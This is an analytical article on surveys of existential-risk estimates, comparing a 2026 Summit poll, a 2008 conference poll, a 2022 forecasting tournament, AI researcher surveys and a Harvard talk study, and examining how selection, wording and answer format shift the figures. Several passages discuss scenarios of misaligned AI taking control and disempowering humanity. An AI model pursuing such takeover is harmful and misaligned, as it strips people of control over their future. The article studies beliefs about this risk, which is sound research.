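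Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the published report. The organisers state that they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. Readers cannot repeat the check because the report includes only summaries and selected comments, not individual answers. At least one percentage is slightly wrong, since 15% of the 58 respondents are listed as choosing technical safety research as a priority, but 9 out of 58 rounds to 16% and 8 out of 58 to 14%. The percentage was probably calculated from 59 people, and the error does not affect the risk estimates.

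### The answers

| Statistic | Answers to the question on risk |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34.1% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) | 24.2 percentage points |
| Interquartile range | 14% to 50% |
| Range | 5% to 95% |

Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common. About a quarter of respondents put the probability of the outcome at 50% or higher, and nobody put it below 5%. Because there were 59 answers, an odd number, at least one person must have given the median answer of 25%. It is not certain that anyone answered 19%, the figure from 2008.

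Nine people answered 70% or more, and their answers contribute at least 10.7 of the mean's 34.1 percentage points. The other 50 answers must average between about 23% and 28%, so the nine high answers account for most of the gap between the mean and the median.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, with an interquartile range of 2031 to 2036. Some would have given earlier dates for office work alone, because they expected robots to take longer. The latest answer was 2045, which is 55 years before the deadline in the risk question, so most respondents would have had little reason to lower their risk estimates to account for AGI arriving after the deadline.

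People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk. The correlation was −0.25, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so a straight line through the AGI dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. If the 59 were a random sample from a larger population, the usual 95% interval for the correlation would be:

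$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(-0.25)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{59-3}}\right)\approx -0.48 \text{ to } 0.01$$

The interval just includes zero, so the relationship could be due to chance. Even a clear correlation would not show that expecting AGI soon makes people more worried, because respondents could have picked up both opinions from the same colleagues.

Nobody gave separate probabilities for different hazards, so it would also be wrong to describe the 25% as the risk from AI. One respondent wrote that competition between companies and countries would lead to superintelligence, which humans could not control. Another was thinking mainly of the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war connected with the collapse of civilisation.

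The questions about resources listed separate problems, but the answers don't show how dangerous respondents thought each one was. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents averaged −0.14 for work against a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They averaged +0.78 for work against people using AI to seize power. Someone could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still answer "less" because it already gets most of the money. A commenter pointed out that the question was also unclear. Some attendees may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another.

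### What respondents counted as disempowerment

The form left "permanent human disempowerment" undefined, and respondents differed over what it covered and how likely it was:

- One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.
- Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. A deliberate handover to a successor species with many of our values would not qualify.
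- A respondent who thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about found disempowerment difficult to define, and asked how far most people control their own time even today.
- Somebody else thought that handing over control would probably go badly, and that extinction was then also quite likely.

The choice of reading can change an answer a great deal. Suppose a respondent assigns an 8% chance to extinction, a 5% chance to AI systems taking control and discarding human values, and a 17% chance to AI systems taking control and preserving those values. They would answer 13% if they take disempowerment to require the loss of human values, and 30% if they do not.

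Two researchers' estimates in the online discussion of the poll imply that humans are much more likely to lose control to AI than to go extinct as a result. One put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. The colleague was counting extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, so the chance of extinction before 2100 could be lower still.

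The organisers present the results as estimates of existential risk, although they acknowledge that disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values survive. The question also leaves out some existential catastrophes. If civilisation collapsed permanently and scattered survivors still ran their own affairs, humanity would have lost most of its potential, but many people would not call the survivors disempowered.

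### Caveats and criticism

The organisers warn that the respondents were self-selected and work on existential risk, so the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided the risk deserved dedicated attention. In a footnote they add that publishing only the answers of people who consented is a further bias. Its direction is hard to guess, because someone with a very high estimate might refuse for fear of looking alarmist, while someone with a low one might not want to disagree with colleagues.

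A commenter thought selection affected the AGI dates too, though less strongly. People who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to go into AI safety, and those who worry mainly about present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend the Summit. The dates look unusually close together. Another commenter compared them with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Judging from a graph, the middle half of those researchers gave median dates for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The 2023 survey question covered the automation of all jobs and the Summit question covered 90% of them, which may explain part of the difference, but the commenter thought most of it came from asking different people.

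A commenter made the most detailed criticism, calling the process an echo chamber, and one of the organisers replied. The commenter said that the organisers invite people partly because they share an outlook, recommend memos by central figures who also share it, poll the guests, and present the result as agreement among leaders.

**Invitations.** The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and mostly an outlook common in effective altruism. The organiser accepted this as fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter said this missed the point, because several groups worry about existential risk without sharing that outlook. The examples were people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people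 close to Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

The organiser's concession doesn't show whether the invitations raised or lowered the 25%, because the missing groups could have moved it either way. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the five people who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70% on his second question, so more guests from MIRI would probably have raised the Summit's figure. More academics might have lowered it.

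Attendees wrote memos for one another before the Summit. The critic complained that several widely read memos by prominent people had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and that the organisers had prioritised them in the reading list. Respondents most wanted extra resources for this same problem. The organiser agreed that some popular memos and some talks on the agenda had stressed AI-enabled human takeover, and that some people had answered the poll after reading the memos.

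But the organiser thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers recommended particular memos only at first, and soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Some of the recommended memos got fewer votes than others, while those on risks from aligned AI did very well. The organiser had also heard disagreements about resources before planning the poll, so many attendees would already have had opinions. Many probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this.

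The votes are weak evidence, because a popular memo can influence people as easily as a recommended one. The timing matters more, and the organisers could check it if they had recorded when each person answered and first opened the memos. The complaint is mainly about the questions on resources, but a memo about permanent dictatorship could also have raised the risk estimates of anyone who counted rule by a few humans as disempowerment.

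The organisers called the respondents leaders and key thinkers, and the critic objected to presenting the results as agreement among such people. The organiser replied that the areas of consensus in the report roughly matched the answers and the memos, and that the main lesson of the poll was how widely the respondents' views varied. Answers to the risk question did vary widely, with the middle half running from 14% to 50%.

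The reply does not address who deserves to be called a thought leader. Another commenter would have used the label for only a few people in each group, and argued that any gathering as large as the Summit mixes people of very different standing. CEA's account of the 2023 event supports this. The organisers wrote that they were not trying to gather the people who did the most valuable work, and that they expected the Summit to be especially useful to people with fewer connections. They may have invited people differently in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell without names or employers.

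### Why 19% and 25% do not show a rise

The 2008 and 2026 polls differ in too many ways for a comparison of their medians to show that researchers became more worried.

| | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Time left until 2100 | About 92 years | About 74 years |
| Respondents | Participants in a conference on many kinds of hazard | People invited to an event on existential risk |
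| Number of respondents | Not published | 59 |
| When they answered | During the conference | Before the event |
| Separate hazards | Eight, each at three severities | None |
| Median | 19% | 25% |

The difference in outcome matters most. A consistent respondent must give "extinction or disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone, so the 2026 wording would tend to produce higher answers even from the same people on the same day. The shorter period tends to lower answers. Someone who answered 19% in 2008, assumed a constant yearly risk and has not changed their mind would put the remaining risk of extinction at 15.6% in 2026. If they also saw a 9.4% chance that people survive but permanently lose control, they would answer 25% to the 2026 question.

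Respondents could answer 25% for different reasons. Someone who puts extinction at 8% and disempowerment with survivors at 17% is much less worried about extinction than the median respondent in 2008. Someone whose 25% is all extinction is more worried, because it implies a constant risk of about 0.39% per year, compared with 0.23% in 2008. The published figures do not show which kind of respondent was more common.

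The format of the questions may also have affected the answers. The list of eight hazards probably raised the 2008 total through unpacking bias. The 2026 question named no hazards, but it did name two outcomes, which could have had a similar, perhaps weaker, effect.

In a comment below *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Aird similarly noted that most published estimates are not directly comparable. To measure a trend, an organiser could ask future Summit guests about extinction separately. The comparison with 2008 would still be shaky, since the respondents to that poll are unidentified.

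### Earlier surveys at related gatherings

CEA had questioned guests at similar events before, but its account of the 2023 Summit mentions no poll. The published surveys from two other series of meetings asked mainly about priorities, and none gives a probability of extinction or existential catastrophe. These sources therefore provide no poll estimates from the years in between.

The EA Leaders Forum brought together senior staff from effective altruism (EA) organisations. The Meta Coordination Forum was for people who work to build the movement. Justen, Base and Li reported a companion survey of AI safety experts in 2023, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the 2024 survey with CEA and the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

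| Survey | Answers | Closest question to a risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Leaders Forum, 2019 | 33 of 56 | Share of EA resources for long-term causes | Mean 54% |
| Meta Coordination Forum, 2023 | 41 of 45 | Share for reducing existential risk | Mean 65% |
| AI safety experts, 2023 | 19 of 54 | Share for AI safety | From about 20% to about 100% |
| Meta Coordination Forum, 2024 | 25 | Share for long-term causes | Mean 45% |

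A share of resources is a poor substitute for a probability, because it also depends on how much money a problem already has and how much good additional money would do. At the Meta Coordination Forum, the average share for AI fell from 47% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. This does not show that the guests thought the danger had nearly halved, because the categories had changed and CEA had picked the 2024 guests with a particular focus on branding and funding. The 2024 guests had 30 minutes for the questionnaire, and some told Rethink Priorities that their answers might have changed with more time.

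The organisers of these surveys made more modest claims about their respondents than the Summit's organisers did in 2026. The 2023 Forum's organisers wrote that readers should treat the results as the average opinion of the people who accepted an invitation, not as what EA leaders think. They also published the names of most invitees. Justen and colleagues described their findings as the views of AI safety experts whom experienced CEA employees know well.

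Two of the surveys did ask for a probability, but it was the probability that some neglected cause deserves more than 20% of the movement's resources. The 25 usable answers in 2019 had a median of 36.5% and a mean of 42.6%. The 31 answers to an almost identical question in 2023 had a median of 10% and a mean of 26%.

The median fell by 26.5 percentage points in four years, more than four times the difference between 19% and 25%, although the question's wording hardly changed. The movement may have become more confident that it had found the right causes, but the guests had also changed and the question was vague. In 2019 one respondent wrote about 100% on a loose reading and 70% on a stricter one, and the organisers recorded 70%. In 2023 several people complained that the question had no time frame and did not define a "cause" or "little attention", and three refused to answer for similar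 reasons.

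## How selection, setting and answer format change the numbers

People who fill in a form at a conference on global catastrophes have chosen to spend several days on the subject. An invented example shows how much this can change the results. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 scientists put some risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 5% of the first group and 60% of the second attend a conference on the risk, there will be 45 attendees from the first group and 60 from the second. The median estimate is 1% among all 1,000 scientists but 30% among the attendees, and the mean rises from 3.9% to about 17.6%.

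Everyone in the room may have answered honestly and carefully. The balance of opinion there depends on the balance outside and on how much keener one group is to attend:

$$\frac{60}{45}=\frac{100}{900}\times\frac{60\%}{5\%}$$

The worried scientists are outnumbered nine to one, so they become the majority at the conference only if they are more than nine times as likely to attend. In the example they are 12 times as likely. If only 40% of them had come, there would have been 40 of them and 45 others, and the median would have been 1%. A bigger conference drawn from 10,000 scientists would not help, because the proportions would be the same if both groups attended at the same rates as before.

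### Selection or knowledge

The conference attendees could still be right. Perhaps the 100 worried scientists are the only ones who have studied the hazard, and the other 900 say 1% because they have never looked into it. The conference median would then be better than the median of a random sample. Volcanologists chose their field too, and most people would still trust them over dentists about eruptions. Attendance figures would look the same whether the attendees knew more or were only more worried, so they can't show which median is better.

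Poll organisers could gather other evidence by recording students' estimates before they take up the subject and again some years later. High estimates at the start would point to selection, while a later rise would point to learning or to the influence of new colleagues. Organisers could also pay a random sample of scientists from other fields to study the hazard for a few weeks. If most of them then gave estimates near 30%, selection would be a poor explanation. Finally, organisers could score both groups on related questions whose answers will soon be known.

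### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts. The rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on short-range questions such as foreign elections or the price of gold.

The study's lead author, the economist Ezra Karger, explained its design in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He had looked for earlier estimates and found little beyond individual opinions and a conference survey in which people had "really quickly written down their forecasts". That survey sounds very much like the 2008 poll.

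The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) approached people who worked on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Karger still calls the group a convenience sample, because it contains only people who wanted to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage quoted in a comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

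Selection could have raised or lowered the estimates. Karger thought that the most worried experts might not have taken part because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may worry more than superforecasters in general. A commenter on the announcement suggested that the tournament was a natural hobby for a superforecaster but a strange commitment for an expert. The experts who signed up might therefore be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out.

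FRI spent about six months on the definitions. In its post on the AI forecasts, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Participants also received background information, including any earlier estimates. The information helped people who knew little about a hazard, but the estimates also gave them a number to anchor on.

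The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts in private.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and everyone could revise.
3. FRI merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants explained their forecasts throughout and wrote more than five million words. FRI paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful, and set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

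FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions because a reward for being right about 2100 would do little to motivate participants. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the other experts would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for topics that are hard to score objectively. The idea is that people trying to predict a well-informed group's answers have to think about the evidence that group will use.

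Karger and his colleagues had tested forecasting rewards on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with checkable answers. One third were rewarded for accuracy, one third for predicting what superforecasters would say, and one third for neither. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. However, the tournament's main results are the participants' own beliefs about long-range risks, for which they received no direct reward.

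### What the participants answered

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes together before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for each hazard.

| Hazard | Catastrophe before 2100 | Extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
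| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The figures for the two kinds of pathogen come from a separate survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders had worried that discussing them would spread dangerous information.

Experts tended to be more worried about risks in their own field than the superforecasters were. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' figure. But both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and similar causes at about 0.004%. Karger took this agreement as a sign that the experts were not just bad at handling small probabilities. The two groups disagreed only where they had no long record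 to consult and had to rely on judgement.

The 2008 medians were higher for every comparable hazard. For extinction by an engineered pandemic, the 2008 figure of 2% is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The gap is much smaller for AI, with 5% in 2008 and 3% among FRI's AI experts. The tournament covered a shorter period, but that explains little of the difference in the totals. At a constant yearly risk, 19% over the 92 years from 2008 becomes 16.4% over the 78 years from 2022, which is still almost three times the experts' 6%. FRI also defined extinction slightly more broadly, which should have raised the answers.

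In the tournament, people who study these hazards gave much lower totals than the 2008 respondents did. We can't tell whether the more careful methods lowered the estimates, because the participants were also different and no group of them filled in a quick form instead.

FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for biological hazards and nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that some people are generally pessimistic. Karger pointed out that the hazards themselves may also be connected, since better AI could make it easier to create a dangerous virus. He did not think the data could separate the two explanations.

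### Four months of argument

The participants hardly persuaded one another. In the first stage, when they forecast privately, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at 0.5% and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

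Even this modest change may not be due to persuasion. Public attention to AI safety was growing during those months, and Karger thought the news might have made the experts less worried. Many participants also left before the end. Commenters on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger considered this a big problem for measuring changes of mind but not for the final medians, because he thought the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

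Some of the debates made no progress. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Several participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

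Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run, an easy mistake to make if most of their colleagues share their view.

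The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Superforecasters were better at this overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

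FRI then held a longer debate with fewer people, in which 22 participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. One group put the risk from AI before 2100 at about 25%, and the other put it at about 0.1%. Karger thought they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed. FRI also asked how they would revise their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to even the most useful of these questions would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point.

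The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including some in which half of humanity dies. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance, up from 0.1% on the earlier question, though they had not changed their minds. The other group gave them 40%. A poll's deadline and choice of outcome can therefore hide or reveal most of a disagreement.

### How accurate the participants were

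By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute could test whether the more worried group knew more. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

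One question was how much money would go into the largest AI training run by 2024. Superforecasters expected about $35 million and experts about $65 million. Before the year was over, Karger thought both figures would prove too low, with the superforecasters further off.

If the experts were more worried because they understood the world better, they might have been expected to forecast these questions more accurately than the less worried group, but they did not. The result is not evidence for the less worried group's view either. Among the experts, accuracy on the short-range questions had no meaningful relationship with the long-range risks they gave. More accurate forecasters tended to give lower risks only among members of the public. People with very different views about 2100 had made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the outcomes in those years could hardly show which of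 them was right.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

FRI also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the same questions to see how ordinary people would answer. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction before 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so Karger at first wondered whether the long tournament had been worth the effort.

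FRI then asked the same group again, using a different form. The form listed ten known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin flip, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. People then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk.

| Outcome before 2100 | Percentage form | "1 in X" form | Ratio |
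|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians of researchers and superforecasters never differ by anywhere near this much. One explanation is that people who consider extinction extremely unlikely write 1% or 5% because these feel like tiny numbers. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalled that she told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about AI, then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

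The new form could also have lowered the answers. FRI later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was at least as unlikely as any example listed. If so, a figure such as 1 in 15 million would depend heavily on which examples FRI picked.

Examples can still improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to about one in 70,000, close to the roughly one in 50,000 that Karger remembered as correct. This is only one guess, and deaths from stings have a known frequency, unlike extinction. But it shows that an answer given without examples is not necessarily more accurate.

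FRI changed both the examples and the number format at once. Commenters on its announcement suggested versions that would separate the two effects, such as rare examples written as percentages or everyday examples written as "1 in X". An organiser could give each of the four combinations to a random quarter of the respondents.

As of the September 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee expected the effect to be weaker for them, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. An effect a thousandth as large would still divide the estimates by several hundred.

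In polls of researchers, whether a percentage overstates the respondent's real estimate probably depends on who is answering. Someone who has thought about the subject for years and writes 25% is unlikely to mean one in a million. Overstatement is a greater risk with, say, an astronomer polled in 2008 who thought extinction by nanotechnology was far-fetched and wrote 1% to say so. Some respondents in that poll did use smaller numbers, since two of its medians were below 0.1%.

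Even surveys that use percentages can differ a good deal. In an earlier survey of the American public by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, more than seven times the 2% in FRI's survey.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The 2008 respondents answered during a conference, so the lectures may have influenced them. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured this kind of influence on a public audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

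Attendees answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. The main question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody outside the AI companies does much to stop them. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

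The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability that at least 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers would raise them was about 1 in 17,000.

The median appears to have moved much further, from 50% to 70%, partly because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range for their calculations. A median calculated this way either stays the same or jumps, and a few people choosing a different range can be enough to move it by 20 points.

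The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. Since only two experts changed their answers, the difference may be due to chance.

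The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Some people may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have given the answer they thought was expected after an evening with the book's author. People also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that beliefs changed, but social pressure could raise both answers.

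This is only indirect evidence about polls of researchers, because the audience was mostly people who worked outside universities or had retired, and the ten "experts" had chosen that label themselves. Researchers on existential risk have usually known the main arguments for years, so the 3-point change among people who had heard a great deal is probably a better guide to them than the 12-point change among newcomers. In Oxford in 2008, though, almost everyone was new to some of the subjects. A physicist who had to estimate the probability of nuclear war just after hearing a lecture on it was in much the same position as the newcomers at Harvard.

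The answers from before the talk also suggest that the event attracted people who were already worried. One question used a sentence from a 2023 public statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At Harvard, 93% of the matched attendees agreed with it before Soares spoke. With the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed in 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI had advanced in the meantime, which may have changed opinions everywhere, but the two Harvard groups differed by more than 50 points.

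Familiarity was unrelated to the estimates people gave before the talk. This is weak evidence that knowledge does not make people more worried, because everyone had chosen to attend. Newcomers who had heard a little and found it unconvincing would probably have stayed at home, which may explain why those who came were as worried as everyone else.

### Researchers chosen by their publications

Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 survey of published AI researchers that a commenter had compared with the Summit poll. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey and invited researchers whether or not they had shown an interest in catastrophes. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The group's 2022 survey also gave a median of 5% for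 an extremely bad outcome, assuming somebody builds human-level AI.

Karger regards the method as better than FRI's in one respect, because readers know which population the respondents came from. The respondents may still differ from the researchers who ignored the invitation. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who build AI for a living may be inclined to see it as safe, and that somebody who thought it likely to kill everyone might have chosen another job. This self-selection could make estimates from AI researchers too low and estimates from AI safety researchers too high.

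| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| FRI's college graduates, percentage form | Extinction from AI before 2100 | 2% |
| FRI's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI before 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Summit guests, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
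| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI, no deadline | 40–60% |

Some of these differences come from the questions, and an assumption like the one at Harvard can change the answers a lot. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the median for extinction before 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without it, their medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%.

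Wording is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers. If the two groups held the same views, at least half of the AI researchers would have had to see large risks from causes other than AI, or a great deal of disempowerment that they did not consider severe. It is more likely that the Summit's guests are much more worried than AI researchers in general, whether because worried people go into the field or because working in it gave them reasons to worry.

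### Which distortions have been measured

The table runs from the distortion with the strongest experimental evidence to those that people have only proposed.

| Possible distortion | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking bias | Experiments with random groups, including doctors | Nobody has tested it on extinction |
| Answer format | The same people gave answers about 600,000 times lower on a second form | Examples and format changed together, and only the public took part |
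| Hearing a talk | The same people's mean rose by about 6 points | No comparison group, and few experts |
| Who attends | Large differences between groups, some with identical wording | Cannot separate selection from knowledge |
| Wording of the outcome | Large differences between surveys, and respondents' own comments | Organisers and respondents changed too |
| Who drops out or declines | FRI counted the dropouts and heard from a few people who declined | Nobody knows what most of them would have answered |
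| Shared reading and pressure to agree with colleagues | Complaints about the Summit, and participants' recollections | No measurement |

A factor can rank high in the table without having a large effect on polls of researchers. Selection ranks below the effect of a talk because no study has isolated it, but it probably matters more. Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's mean was already 34 points above the AI researchers' mean, and his talk raised it by about six points.
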